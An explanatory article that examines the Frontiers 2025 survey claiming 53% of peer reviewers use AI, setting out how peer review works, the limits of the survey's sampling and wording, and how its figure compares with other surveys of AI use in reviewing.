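# The Frontiers survey of AI use by peer reviewers

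## Peer review, AI tools and the publisher behind the survey

In peer review, researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference decides whether to accept it. These reviewers, also called referees, work in the same field as the authors but took no part in the study. They judge whether the methods are sound, whether the evidence supports the conclusions and whether the work adds anything new, then advise an editor, who makes the decision. The practice became standard at scientific journals in the second half of the twentieth century.

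Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, peer reviewers have been able to get help from large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that write and answer in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. It is hard to establish how many reviewers use them, because reviewing happens in private and many reviewers do not mention the help they had. In December 2025, the scientific publisher Frontiers reported in a press release, *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace*, that 53% of reviewers use AI, based on a survey of 1,645 researchers.

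### From submission to decision

An author uploads a manuscript to the journal's submission system. The publisher's staff first check it for plagiarism, manipulated images, missing ethics approvals and signs that it came from a "paper mill", a business that sells fabricated studies. Software, some of it AI, now does much of this screening.

The manuscript then goes to an editor, who at most journals is also a working scientist at a university. If the editor finds the paper unsuitable, they can reject it without sending it to reviewers, which publishers call a desk rejection. Otherwise the editor invites reviewers until enough agree, commonly two or three.

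Each reviewer reads the manuscript and writes a report, usually within a few weeks. Frontiers tells new reviewers, in its introduction *What is peer review and why does it matter?*, to assess the manuscript's validity, originality, clarity and contribution to the field. Reviewers make recommendations, which often disagree, and the editor weighs their reports and decides whether to accept the paper, reject it or ask for a revision. Authors who revise answer each objection, and the same reviewers often read the new version. After acceptance, the publisher copy-edits and typesets the article, registers it with the indexes that researchers search, and archives it.

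The manuscript is confidential during peer review. It contains unpublished data and ideas that a competitor could use, and the reviewer is trusted to keep them private. A reviewer who pastes the text into an outside chatbot shares it with another company, which is one of the main reasons journals give for restricting AI.

### Unpaid work, and fewer people willing to do it

Paying peer reviewers remains "vanishingly rare", according to Times Higher Education's *Can journals that pay peer reviewers succeed?* (2026). Bergstrom and Gross (2026) point out in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* that a journal short of reviewers therefore cannot raise wages as other employers do. Much of the work falls to graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors, according to the information scientist Verma (2026) in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead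 of Breaking It?*. Among the exceptions to unpaid reviewing is the journal Biology Open, which pays £220 per manuscript to reviewers who deliver on time and whose reports satisfy the editors. The average review time under that scheme was just over five working days, down from more than seven weeks, according to Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days*.

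The best figures on the supply of reviewers come from Silverchair, the company behind ScholarOne, a submission system that many journals use. Its records show that the pool of reviewers grew by 54% between 2018 and 2025, but editors now send an average of 4.5 invitations to secure one review, nearly double the 2018 figure. For every 100 invitations, they wait a combined 407 days for people who end up refusing or never answering. *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026), a summary by the American standards body NISO, adds that invitations have more than doubled since 2018, while the share that reviewers accept fell from 43% to 22% by 2024. The figures are rounded and cover slightly different years, but they suggest that most of the editors' extra effort has only kept the number of reviews about the same.

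Meanwhile, the number of indexed articles rose by about 47% between 2016 and 2022, faster than the number of practising scientists, according to an analysis cited by Day, Xhabija and Gopalan (2026) in *LLM tool use in manuscript review*. Manuscripts have also become harder to judge, they add, because a single paper may combine cell biology, genomics, computer modelling and clinical data, and few reviewers know all of these well.

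The most quoted example of growth is the annual meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the large conferences in AI research. AAAI (2026) counted nearly 29,000 submissions to the main track of its 2026 meeting. About 23,000 went on to review after compliance checks, nearly twice as many as the year before. Taken alone, this is weak evidence that submissions are growing faster than the supply of reviewers, because AAAI also expanded its reviewing committee to more than 28,000 people, nearly three times its earlier size. It did this by requiring all submitting authors to join the reviewer pool unless something serious prevented them. At least close to two thirds of the committee must therefore have been people who did not serve the year before, so the strain at AAAI shows more in who reviews than in the number of reviewers.

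In Bergstrom and Gross's mathematical model, authors decide whether to submit to a prestigious journal by weighing the chance of acceptance, *a*, and the reward for success, *v*, against the cost of trying, *c* (chiefly delay). They submit when *a* × *v* is at least *c*, so if *v* is five times *c*, a one-in-five chance is enough. Careless reviewing improves the odds of weaker papers, so more authors submit. Editors then have to give their good reviewers more work or turn to less qualified ones, which makes reviews less accurate again and leads still more authors to submit. This loop is a theoretical result, which Bergstrom and Gross illustrate with worked examples, not journal records. It implies that faster reviewing would not solve the problem by itself, because an AI tool that saved reviewers time but made their verdicts less reliable would bring in more papers.

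Organizations disagree about how badly peer review is strained. Silverchair's report, as quoted by NISO, describes it as "unevenly, inefficiently, under accumulating strain, but working". The Research on Research Institute interviewed 39 funders, publishers, policymakers and others for *The Future of Peer Review* (2026), and describes peer review as "at a breaking point". Neither organization disputes that reviewers are short of time, and a tool that can read a forty-page manuscript in seconds has an obvious appeal to them.

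### What a reviewer does, and what an LLM can do for them

"Using AI to review" can mean anything from correcting punctuation to handing over the whole review, so it helps to break reviewing into its steps.

| Step | What the reviewer does | What the reviewer can ask an LLM to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Works out what the authors claim and on what evidence | Summarise the paper, list its claims, explain an unfamiliar technique |
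| Checking methods and statistics | Asks whether the design can support the conclusion and whether the numbers are right | Redo calculations, compare the text with the tables and figures, go through the code |
| Searching the literature | Looks for earlier work that the authors missed or misreported | Find related papers, check that the cited ones exist and support the claims |
| Judging novelty and importance | Decides whether the result is new and whether it matters to the field | Offer an opinion on both, propose a score |
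| Writing the report | Sets out strengths, faults, requests and a recommendation | Correct the English, turn notes into paragraphs, or draft the entire report |

Day and colleagues think current models are comparatively good at checking calculations, cited sources, submitted code, and whether the text agrees with the figures, all tedious checks that overworked reviewers tend to skip. They trust the models less on the customs of a narrow specialty or on whether a finding is new. They expect these strengths and weaknesses to change as models improve, and want journals to retest them periodically.

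Vicario (2026), Frontiers' director of research integrity, draws a similar boundary in *Now Is the Time for AI in Peer Review*. Vicario would let AI help with summaries, language and structure but leave judgments of novelty, significance and scientific rigour to people. Day and colleagues would go further on rigour by also letting a model assess a study's statistical power (its chance of detecting a real effect) and evaluate the chosen methods, provided the reviewer personally checks and justifies each point. Both want a human to be responsible for the review.

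In an *AI-assisted review*, a person makes the judgments and AI helps with tasks such as polishing or summarising. For example, a reviewer might read the paper, write up its faults and have a chatbot tidy the grammar. In an *AI-written review*, an LLM produces all or most of the text, as when a reviewer uploads the paper, asks for a review and pastes in the answer.

Real cases fall between the two definitions, because one depends on who made the judgments and the other on who produced the text. A reviewer may jot down five objections and have a model expand them into two pages. The judgments are the reviewer's own, but anyone who sees only the finished report will struggle to tell it from one whose author never opened the paper. Another reviewer may ask a model to assess the paper, agree with the result, and write it up in their own words. The text then shows no trace of the model, though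 it did the most important part of the work. A survey and a text analysis can therefore disagree without either being wrong. A survey can detect help at any step in the table, if people admit to it, whereas a text analysis mostly detects help at the last step.

According to a note at the end of Vicario's article, Claude had helped polish the text, but the content and argument were human. Two commenters still suspected that an LLM had written it. One of the site's editors, who had seen the piece through several rounds of revision, assured them that AI had not generated it, or at least not all of it.

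### Conferences are not journals

Much of the evidence on AI in reviewing comes from AI research conferences, especially the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In computer science, a conference paper is a full publication and often helps a career more than a journal article does. Conferences also review submissions differently from journals.

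A conference has to judge all its submissions at once, before a fixed date, while a journal takes manuscripts all year and waits for its reviewers. For its 2026 meeting, AAAI took full papers until 1 August 2025. It scheduled the first round of reviewing from 12 August to 1 September and the first rejections for 15 September. An algorithm assigned 22,495 papers to 24,854 reviewers in that round, giving each paper a set number of reviewers and limiting how many papers each reviewer got. Each paper went to one senior committee member and three ordinary ones, including one "reciprocal" reviewer, who reviews in return for having their own submission considered. AAAI could reject papers with overwhelmingly negative reports at that stage, so that reviewers in the second round could concentrate on the rest.

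Conference reviewers also give scores, on forms that vary. For example, Verma followed the reviewer guidelines of a computational linguistics conference in an experiment that had AI models rate papers from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, including originality, impact and overall recommendation. Journal reviewers more often tick a recommendation such as "minor revision" and put the substance in prose. Conference authors can usually answer their reviewers in a short rebuttal, but conferences rarely allow the long exchange of revised versions that journals do. Bergstrom and Gross note that NeurIPS, another big AI conference, rules out revision and re-review altogether to limit the workload.

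The most useful difference for studying AI use is that some conferences publish their reviews, while most journals do not. ICLR posts its reviews on the open website OpenReview, including those of rejected papers, so researchers can compare tens of thousands of scored reports from before and after ChatGPT. But ICLR's reviewers are unusual. They build or study AI for a living, many are young, they face a hard deadline, and some review because the rules require it. All of that could push their use of LLMs above that of reviewers for a botany or surgery journal, so a percentage measured at ICLR should not be taken as the rate across science.

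### Frontiers

Frontiers, based in Lausanne, Switzerland, publishes only in journals. According to its page *Our impact*, it runs 222 of them and has published 695,000 articles, all open access, or free for anyone to read. Authors, or others on their behalf, pay a charge to publish each article, and *Fee policy* describes these charges as the publisher's only source of revenue. For the most expensive article types, they range from 1,495 to 3,150 Swiss francs depending on the journal. The average is 2,511 US dollars, according to Frontiers' own comparison of 2024 prices. Universities often pay through agreements with the publisher, and authors without funds can apply for a discount.

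The charge is due only when a paper passes review. Rejected papers bring in no revenue but still take staff time, and some Frontiers journals reject up to 75% of submissions. External editors, whom the publisher describes as independent, decide which papers to accept.

Frontiers has a stake in the subject of its survey. It makes money by publishing papers, which requires a steady supply of reviews. It also builds AI tools for reviewers and campaigns for rules that allow such tools. This is a reason to read the survey's questions and percentages closely, though it is not evidence that they are wrong.

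Frontiers' position has been consistent. The December 2025 release called for mandatory transparency about AI use, training for researchers, stronger oversight and fair access to trustworthy tools. In April 2026 the publisher issued guidance meant to replace plain "allowed / not allowed" rules, and two months later Vicario argued that blanket bans only lead reviewers to hide their use of AI. Frontiers still forbids its reviewers to upload manuscripts to outside AI tools and points them to its in-house assistant, *AIRA Review Guide*, whose use they must declare. It based its case for the April guidance partly on the survey. Research Information's *Frontiers issues AI guidance spanning full publishing lifecycle* reports the argument that, since most reviewers already use AI, policy should reflect that and not impose restrictive controls.

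## What the Frontiers survey asked and what it found

Frontiers published its results on 15 December 2025 in a whitepaper, *Unlocking AI's untapped potential* (2025). It surveyed 1,645 active researchers worldwide in May and June of that year, so the "now" in its headline figure refers to six months before publication. The survey covered writing and editing papers as well as reviewing them, and some of its percentages describe AI use in general. In the foreword, the publisher's chief executive, Kamila Markram, calls the study the first of its kind, mentions previous surveys, and says this one differs in measuring where and how researchers seek training in AI.

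Frontiers issued the press release and *AI in peer review* (2025), an article of advice for early-career researchers, on the same day. It does not explain in either how it recruited the respondents, which affects how well they represent reviewers in general, or how many of them review papers. We therefore cannot work out from these announcements how many people the 53% represents. It would be about 870 if all 1,645 respondents were reviewers, but 530 if only 1,000 were.

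### What the 53% counts

The question in the whitepaper was "How often do you use AI tools when peer reviewing articles?" Questions like this usually come with a scale that starts at "never", and the 53% appears to include everyone who chose any other answer. Frontiers does not list the answer options in its announcements, but its descriptions of the result fit this reading. The press release says 53% of reviewers are "now using" AI, while *AI in peer review* says the same 53% "have tried" it. A reviewer who once asked a chatbot to fix a paragraph has tried AI, but few people would say that reviewer now uses it.

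It is safer to say that reviewers "have tried" AI, because Frontiers follows the figure in the whitepaper with the remark that "regular use remains limited". The press release omits this remark and describes AI as part of "everyday peer review". Trade press followed the press release, and Labmate Online's *Frontiers whitepaper finds that artificial intelligence has become embedded in peer review practice* (2025) describes AI as part of "routine peer review". The share of reviewers who use AI often or every time would show which description is right, but Frontiers doesn't give that figure in either announcement.

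The 53% is also a share of people, and the share of reviews written with AI could be much lower. Suppose that 100 reviewers each write ten reviews a year, and that 40 of them use AI for one review, 13 use it for all ten and 47 never use it. Then 53% of them would be AI users, but only 170 of their 1,000 reviews, or 17%, would have involved AI. To estimate the share of reviews from a question about how often people use AI, we would need to know how many people chose each answer and how many reviews they wrote.

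"AI tools" is also a broad term. Respondents could reasonably have counted translation software or grammar checkers as well as chatbots built on LLMs. Frontiers quotes an early-career researcher who called AI "useful for translations". The 53% may therefore include both reviewers who write their reports in Portuguese and translate them by machine and reviewers who have a chatbot write the whole report.

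NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026) overstated the figure further, as "over half of all researchers globally". Frontiers' figure covers only reviewers who answered its survey. Many researchers rarely or never review papers, so they had little or no chance to use AI for it.

### How fast use was growing

NISO made a more serious mistake about the trend when it reported that only 24% of researchers had used AI for peer review in 2024, which would mean that use more than doubled in about a year. In the whitepaper, 24% is the share of reviewers who "have increased their AI use in the past year". That group can include both new users and existing users who used AI more. The news site NextShark reported the figure correctly in *Half of peer reviewers now use AI*.

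The survey's numbers rule out NISO's version if respondents answered consistently. Out of every 100 reviewers, 53 used AI in mid-2025 and 24 had increased their use over the previous year. At least 29 therefore used AI without having increased their use, so they must already have been using it a year earlier. This means the share of reviewers using AI in 2024 was at least 29%, and higher if some of the 24 were existing users. The share grew by at most 24 percentage points over the year.

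One reviewer quoted in the whitepaper had started using AI only about four months before, and reported that it had "substantially cut down on time needed for each review". Some reviewers were clearly new to AI, but the survey does not support the press release's statement that adoption "is accelerating". A single question about the past year can show that use is rising, but Frontiers would need a comparable figure for an earlier year to show that it is rising faster than before.

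### Experience, and the 87%

Among reviewers with up to five years' experience, 61% used AI, compared with 45% of those with 15 years or more. In *AI in peer review*, Frontiers says that these reviewers use AI "regularly", but the figures are much more likely to be the 53% of all reviewers who used AI at all, broken down by experience. NISO presents them that way, as rates of using AI in peer review. If they counted only regular users, and the rate for reviewers with between five and 15 years' experience fell somewhere in the middle, regular users would make up between 45% and 61% of all reviewers. That would leave few or no occasional users in the 53%, and it would be hard to reconcile with Frontiers' description of regular use as limited.

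Frontiers' article *AI in peer review* reports that 87% of early-career researchers "already use AI tools", far more than at any other career stage. This figure covers AI use for any purpose, not just peer review. The article introduces it with examples from research work in general, such as drafting manuscripts, organising ideas and exploring literature, and turns to peer review only afterwards.

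The press release omits that distinction. Under a headline about peer reviewers, Frontiers lists "early-career researchers (87% adoption)" together with China at 77% and Africa at 66%, without saying what the researchers had adopted AI for. Four days later Labmate Online wrote that "87 per cent reported use", also in an article about peer review. NextShark wrote that 87% of early-career researchers reported using AI "for manuscript evaluation". That is wrong, because the survey found that 61% of them used AI for reviewing.

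If the two figures describe roughly the same people, about a quarter of early-career researchers use AI in their work but not when they review. Some of them may not review papers at all. Others may avoid using AI when they review because of the rules. Frontiers quotes one early-career researcher who said, "I don't know what journals allow," and another who was afraid of using AI incorrectly.

### Differences between regions

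Region made a larger difference than experience. The gap between the newest and the most senior reviewers was 16 percentage points, while the gap between reviewers in China and those in North America was 46.

| Reviewers | Share who use AI in peer review |
|---|---|
| All | 53% |
| Up to 5 years' experience | 61% |
| 15 or more years' experience | 45% |
| China | 77% |
| Africa | 65% or 66% |
| Europe | 46% |
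| North America | 31% |

NISO gives 65% for Africa and Frontiers' press release gives 66%, a negligible difference. NISO describes the regional figures as use of AI in peer review. The figures are consistent with that description, since some are above 53% and others below, as expected if 53% is their overall average.

Because these rates differ so much, the overall figure depends heavily on where the respondents live. A sample with many Chinese reviewers would produce a much higher total than one drawn mostly from the United States and Canada, even if nobody's habits changed. "More than half of reviewers" therefore overstates AI use in North America, where fewer than a third used it, and understates use in China.

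Language may explain part of the difference. Frontiers mentions checking clarity "when English isn't a first language" as one reason early-career researchers use AI, and the same need could explain a high rate in China and a low one in North America. It cannot be the whole explanation, because most European researchers also work in a second language and fewer than half of the reviewers there used AI. Age could matter too. If the Chinese respondents were younger than the North American ones, some of the difference between regions could be due to experience, or some of the difference between experience levels could be due to region. Frontiers' announcements do not compare reviewers with similar experience in different regions, which would be needed to separate the two effects.

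### What reviewers used AI for

According to NISO, the most common use of AI was writing the report (59%), followed by summarising the paper's findings (29%) and flagging possible misconduct (28%). These figures total more than 100%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one task. Frontiers adds in *AI in peer review* that around 19% used AI to examine methods, statistics or the logic of the argument.

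Neither organisation says what these are percentages of, but the 59% cannot be a share of all reviewers when only 53% use AI at all. It is most probably a share of those who do. On that assumption, multiplying each figure by 0.53 gives the share of all reviewers:

| Task | Reported share | Share of all reviewers, if the reported share is of AI users |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the report | 59% | about 31% |
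| Summarising findings | 29% | about 15% |
| Flagging misconduct | 28% | about 15% |
| Examining methods, statistics or logic | about 19% | about 10% |

The last row is the least certain because Frontiers gives the figure as "a small group, around 19%" directly after a sentence about the 53%, and could mean 19% of AI users or of all reviewers. Either way, at least four in five reviewers did not use AI to check the science.

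Roughly three in ten reviewers used AI to help write a report. Frontiers describes this task as "drafting or polishing review reports", which covers both AI-assisted and AI-written reviews, and the published percentages do not separate the two.

In the whitepaper's foreword, Markram complains that reviewers mostly use AI for "surface tasks" such as polishing language, drafting text and administration, when it could do more for rigour and reproducibility. The task figures broadly support this, except that flagging misconduct was about as common as summarising. Flagging misconduct is hardly a surface task, since a wrong suspicion can damage an author and a missed fabrication can end up in print. The figure does not distinguish between running a plagiarism check and asking a chatbot whether the data look invented, though these differ a good deal in reliability.

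### How researchers learned to use it

*AI in peer review* reports that 35% of all the researchers surveyed were self-taught in AI and 18% did nothing to make sure that they used it well. Frontiers does not specify whether these were answers to the same question, or whether people could give more than one answer. If they were answers to the same question and each person could give only one, more than half had no instruction from anybody else. If people could give several, some of the self-taught may also have taken a course. The figures include researchers who do not review.

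Frontiers reports that early-career researchers, who use AI the most, often receive the least formal training, and that many learned by trial and error, from people they know or by experimenting online. The publisher bases much of its argument on this. Its whitepaper treats training as one of three "gaps" between how researchers use AI and how they could, alongside trust and policy, and bases its recommendations on all three.

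### The 75% who cannot tell

NextShark reported that 75% of researchers "cannot tell if journals use the technology themselves", and contrasted this with the 53% of reviewers who use AI. The 75% figure does not appear in Frontiers' press release or in *AI in peer review*, so it comes from press reports, and the wording of the survey question is uncertain.

The meaning of the 75% figure depends on how the question was worded. If Frontiers asked whether journals use AI and 75% ticked "don't know", many of them may never have looked into it. If it asked whether journals make their use of AI clear and 75% said no, they were criticizing publishers. NextShark also refers to AI in "editorial or production workflows", which could include anything from plagiarism screening and typesetting to choosing reviewers. A researcher who knows that journals scan manuscripts for copied text might still not know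 whether AI had any part in the decision to reject a paper.

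## How far the 53% can be trusted, and what other surveys found

Frontiers surveyed only a small fraction of the world's reviewers, so chance alone will have moved its result a little. For a random sample, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share who gave a particular answer and *n* is the number of people who answered. With *p* = 0.53 and *n* = 1,645, the margin is 2.4 percentage points either way, which gives a range of about 50.6% to 55.4%. If Frontiers repeated the survey many times with fresh random samples, about 95 in 100 of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true share.

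This margin assumes that all 1,645 respondents were reviewers. With 1,000 reviewers it would be 3.1 points, and with 500 it would be 4.4. Either range would extend just below half, which makes the "most" in Frontiers' headline less certain.

Sampling error is still the smallest worry, because the formula for the margin of error covers only chance variation in who was sampled. It is accurate only if every reviewer was equally likely to be sampled and everyone sampled answered truthfully. If Frontiers had surveyed ten times as many people from the same source, the margin would have shrunk to under one point, but any bias in the source would have been just as large.

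### Invitations and replies

When Frontiers announced the results, it did not say how it had recruited respondents. The easiest way for a publisher to find them is through its own mailing list. If Frontiers did that, the sample would over-represent people who already publish in or review for its journals, and who may have come across its in-house AI assistant while doing so.

Two other surveys from mid-2025 reported in full how they recruited people, and both had very low response rates. For *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025), the physics publisher IOP Publishing emailed 30,570 people who had reviewed or co-authored a paper for its journals in the previous six months, and 348 (1.1%) responded. For *Attitudes and perceptions toward the use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026), Ng, Bhavsar and colleagues emailed corresponding authors on recent medical papers. About half of the 66,679 delivered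 emails went unopened, and 1,260 people (1.9%) responded.

Only 1 or 2 in every 100 people invited answered the survey, so the result depends heavily on why they chose to. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day may find a survey about AI more interesting than someone who has never opened it. If AI users were twice as likely to answer as non-users, a true share of 36% would produce the published 53%, because there would be 72 replies from users for every 64 from non-users. If non-users were instead twice as likely to answer, perhaps because they oppose AI and want to be heard, the true share would be about 69%. At response rates this low, "twice as likely" might mean only that 2% of one group replied and 1% of the other.

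### The mix of regions

The table applies the four regional rates from NISO to two invented samples to show how much the regional mix alone can change the total.

| Region | Share who use AI in reviewing | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 77% | 10% | 40% |
| Africa | 65% | 10% | 20% |
| Europe | 46% | 40% | 25% |
| North America | 31% | 40% | 15% |
| **Total using AI** | | **45%** | **60%** |

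Each total adds up each region's rate multiplied by its share of the sample. For sample A that is 7.7 + 6.5 + 18.4 + 12.4, or 45%. For sample B it is 30.8 + 13.0 + 11.5 + 4.7, or 60%. The regional rates are the same in both samples, so AI users are a minority in A and a majority in B only because the mix of regions differs. The 15-point gap is about six times the margin of sampling error.

Real samples do differ this much. Among IOP Publishing's respondents, the largest national groups were Indian (62 people) and Chinese (51), while 24 people were from the United States. In the survey by Ng and colleagues, 39% of respondents worked in the Americas and 35% in Europe. Researchers usually correct for such differences by weighting the answers so that each region counts in proportion to its share of all reviewers, which requires a good estimate of where reviewers work. The four rates here also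 leave out India, Japan and Latin America, among others.

### What people admit to, and what they call AI

The 53% could be too high if AI enthusiasts were more likely to answer the survey, or too low if some reviewers hid their AI use. Many reviewers have a reason to hide it, since publishers such as Frontiers restrict outside AI tools and IOP Publishing bans its reviewers from using AI at all.

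The best evidence on this comes from ICML 2026, where the organisers banned some reviewers from using LLMs and let others use them for limited purposes. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed the reviewers anonymously afterwards for *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. Of the reviewers under the ban, 22.5% said they had used an LLM anyway, as did 91.5% of those who were allowed to.

Some of that difference arose because reviewers followed the rules, which 62% of the non-users who gave a reason mentioned. But the 22.5% figure for LLM use under the ban is probably too low. The organisers did not send the survey to reviewers they had already caught breaking the ban, about 1% or 2% of the total. Another 124 respondents said they were unsure which rule had applied to them, and the published totals imply that at least 78 of them had used an LLM. Kim and colleagues think some may have been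 reluctant to say which rule it was. Software that estimates whether an LLM wrote a text also classed only about half of a sample of reviews written under the ban as human-written, although 77.5% of the reviewers under it reported no use. Such software makes mistakes, and reviewers who obeyed the rule may have been more willing to fill in the survey, so the gap is not an exact measure of concealment.

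Researchers seem more willing to admit AI use in a survey than to a journal. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reports that only 76 of more than 75,000 papers analysed by Peking University disclosed the use of AI writing tools. In a survey by Oxford University Press, nearly half of journal authors did not acknowledge the full extent of their AI use, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026). Both findings concern authors, whose incentives differ from those of reviewers, but they suggest that a survey, though imperfect, measures AI use more accurately than a count of formal declarations.

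Respondents also have to decide what counts as AI. When IOP Publishing asked which AI tools people had used for reviewing, most named chatbots such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini. Others named Turnitin, best known for plagiarism checks, and Connected Papers, which maps related articles. Frontiers' question was just as broad. Ng and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking only about chatbots.

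### Physicists and doctors in 2025

IOP Publishing ran its survey in August 2025, two months after Frontiers finished. It asked whether people had "ever used any AI tools" to support them in peer review, and 113 of the 348 respondents (32%) said yes. Chance could shift that figure by about five points either way, far too little to explain the gap between it and Frontiers' 53%.

The 113 users then ticked the ways in which they had used AI, and about half ticked more than one.

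| Use | Number | Share of the 113 users | Share of all 348 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the grammar and flow of a finished review | 73 | 65% | 21% |
| Digest or summarise the article | 46 | 41% | 13% |
| Translate a review into English | 30 | 27% | 9% |
| Expand a short review or list of points | 15 | 13% | 4% |
| Upload part of an article and ask for a review | 6 | 5% | 2% |
| Upload a full article and ask for a review | 6 | 5% | 2% |

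Most of this is AI-assisted reviewing. At most 12 people, or 3% of respondents, admitted to asking a chatbot for the review itself, and the number is lower if anyone ticked both of the last two options.

Feetham-Walker (2025), who manages reviewer engagement at IOP Publishing, makes a more alarming claim in *How is AI used in peer review?*, that 13% of reviewers upload entire manuscripts to chatbots to summarise or digest them. The 13% is the 46 of 348 respondents, shown in the second row, who said they had used AI to summarise an article. Some could have pasted in only the abstract or a difficult section. Many probably did upload the whole paper, since that is the easiest way to get a summary, but the survey had no question about what they uploaded for a summary. Only the six respondents who wanted a review of the article definitely reported uploading all of it.

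The same researchers were less relaxed about reviewers using AI on their own papers. In that case, 57% said they would be unhappy if a reviewer used AI to write the report, and 42% if a reviewer used AI to augment it. Only 19% disagreed with the first statement. IOP Publishing concludes that researchers may be more comfortable using AI on other people's work than having others use it on theirs. They may not be hypocritical, though, because the most common use was polishing a finished review. Very few had asked AI to write one, which was the use that upset the most people.

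Ng and colleagues collected their answers between 28 April and 16 June 2025, almost exactly when Frontiers ran its survey, and published the results in October 2026. They accepted only people who had reviewed for a medical journal in the previous two years. Of the 1,058 who said whether they had ever used a chatbot for reviewing, 30% had. Use was more common among men (37%) than women (24%), and among researchers in the first ten years of their careers (38%) than senior ones (25%).

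This survey also shows how often people used AI. To give feedback to authors, 11% of the medical reviewers used a chatbot often or always, 16% rarely or sometimes, and 73% never. Only 8% used one often or always to summarise a manuscript's question and findings. The share of people who have tried AI can therefore be several times the share who rely on it.

### Wiley and Springer Nature

Before 2025, the usual point of comparison was a survey by the publisher Wiley, which collected 4,946 responses in August and September 2024, according to *Wiley study identifies emerging AI research applications* (2025). IOP Publishing cites the survey as finding that 12% of researchers used AI for "assistance in peer reviewing articles from other researchers". The Decoder's *Scientists see potential in AI, but hesitate to embrace it, survey finds* reports much higher use in research generally, with 45% of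 Wiley's first 1,043 respondents using AI tools in their research.

Wiley repeated the study in 2025 with more than 2,400 researchers and found that the share using AI tools for any purpose had risen from 57% to 84%, according to Knowledgespeak's *AI adoption among researchers has reached 84% as expectations undergo major adjustment*. If use in reviewing had grown in the same proportion, the 12% would have become about 18%. This is a rough guess, since the two groups of respondents and the questions may differ, but it suggests that a year's growth could explain only part of the gap between Wiley's 12% and Frontiers' 53%.

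Springer Nature and the consultancy TBI Communications surveyed 1,017 researchers in 2025. Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl (2026), in *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge*, report that 69% used AI frequently or occasionally in research or publishing. On peer review, they report only expectations: 59% thought AI could speed up feedback and 41% expected clearer comments from reviewers. The survey therefore can't be used to check the 53%. It also found that 87% of PhD students were likely to follow, recommend or submit to a journal that builds AI into its work, which readers could easily confuse with Frontiers' figure for early-career researchers.

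Enago's *How AI Is Shaping Peer Review in 2025* (2025), a smaller survey, adds little. Its 124 respondents included editors and publishers as well as reviewers, and Enago sells services to authors.

### Surveys from 2026

The largest survey of reviewers in 2026 was at ICML and ran from 5 to 19 July. Of the 1,311 reviewers who responded, 662 (50.5%) said they had used an LLM while reviewing for that year's conference. The respondents were about 7% of all ICML reviewers, a low response rate but higher than in the surveys by IOP Publishing and by Ng and colleagues.

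The result is close to Frontiers' 53%, but neither figure should be used to confirm the other. ICML's total is an average of very different groups, and it depends on how many reviewers the organisers placed under each rule. It might have been nearer 22.5% if every reviewer had been under the ban, and nearer 91.5% if all had been under the looser rule. The gap between those two figures somewhat overstates the effect of the rules, because many reviewers had stated a preference, which the organisers respected. ICML's question was also narrower than Frontiers' in one respect, since it covered a single round of reviewing in the first months of 2026.

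Kim and colleagues could check one way in which their respondents were unusual. Winners of the conference's top reviewing award made up 41% of those who answered the question about awards, but only 25% of all reviewers. Weighting the answers to correct for this moved the share who had broken the ban only from 22.5% to 23.3%. The same method cannot correct for interest in AI, because nobody knows how interested the other 93% of reviewers were.

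*The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (Bogner and Verdecchia, 2026) reports a much smaller survey of 120 reviewers in a field that studies how people build software. They were recruited through conference committees, personal contacts and social media. Seventy did not use LLMs when reviewing, so 50 (42%) did. With so few respondents, sampling error alone could shift that figure by nearly nine percentage points either way. Most respondents held tenured posts, 77 worked in Europe and none worked in Africa. In Frontiers' survey, being tenured, working in Europe and working outside Africa were all associated with lower use.

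The software engineers used LLMs mainly on their own prose. Thirty-nine had used one to improve the presentation of a review, and 22 to make a review more polite. Eleven had asked for a summary of the paper, four for a list of its key problems, and one for a full draft to refine by hand. But when Bogner and Verdecchia asked about common faults in other people's reviews of the same papers, 20 respondents named AI-generated reviews. Several may have seen reviews by the same few people, and a stilted human review can look like a chatbot's. Still, the contrast is a reason to doubt that reviewers who have an LLM do the whole review are as rare as surveys suggest.

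Bogner and Verdecchia also asked people to rate their own reviews, and 103 of the 120 rated their quality high or very high. Only 29 said the same of the reviews they received. Bogner and Verdecchia suspect that this is partly because unusually conscientious reviewers answered the survey and partly because respondents overrated their own work. Both factors are likely to affect answers about AI as well.

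### Why the results differ

| Survey | When | Who answered | Use asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiley | 2024 | Researchers in over 70 countries | AI for help in reviewing others' articles | 12% |
| Ng and colleagues | April to June 2025 | 1,058 medical reviewers | Ever used a chatbot for reviewing | 30% |
| Frontiers | May and June 2025 | 1,645 researchers, of whom an unstated number review | How often they use AI tools when reviewing | 53% |
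| IOP Publishing | August 2025 | 348 physical scientists | Ever used AI tools in reviewing | 32% |
| Bogner and Verdecchia | Published June 2026 | 120 software-engineering reviewers | LLMs when reviewing | 42% |
| Kim and colleagues | July 2026 | 1,311 ICML reviewers | LLMs while reviewing for ICML 2026 | 50.5% (22.5% under the ban, 91.5% where allowed) |

Surveys from the same period disagree too much for growth in AI use to be the main reason the table's figures differ. Frontiers' figures imply that at least 29% of its reviewers were already using AI in mid-2024, but Wiley found 12% a few months later. Part of that gap must arise because Wiley surveyed researchers in general, including some who never review. Use has surely grown, though, and among the medical reviewers in 2025, 30% had used a chatbot for reviewing while 40% thought they were likely or very likely to do so in future.

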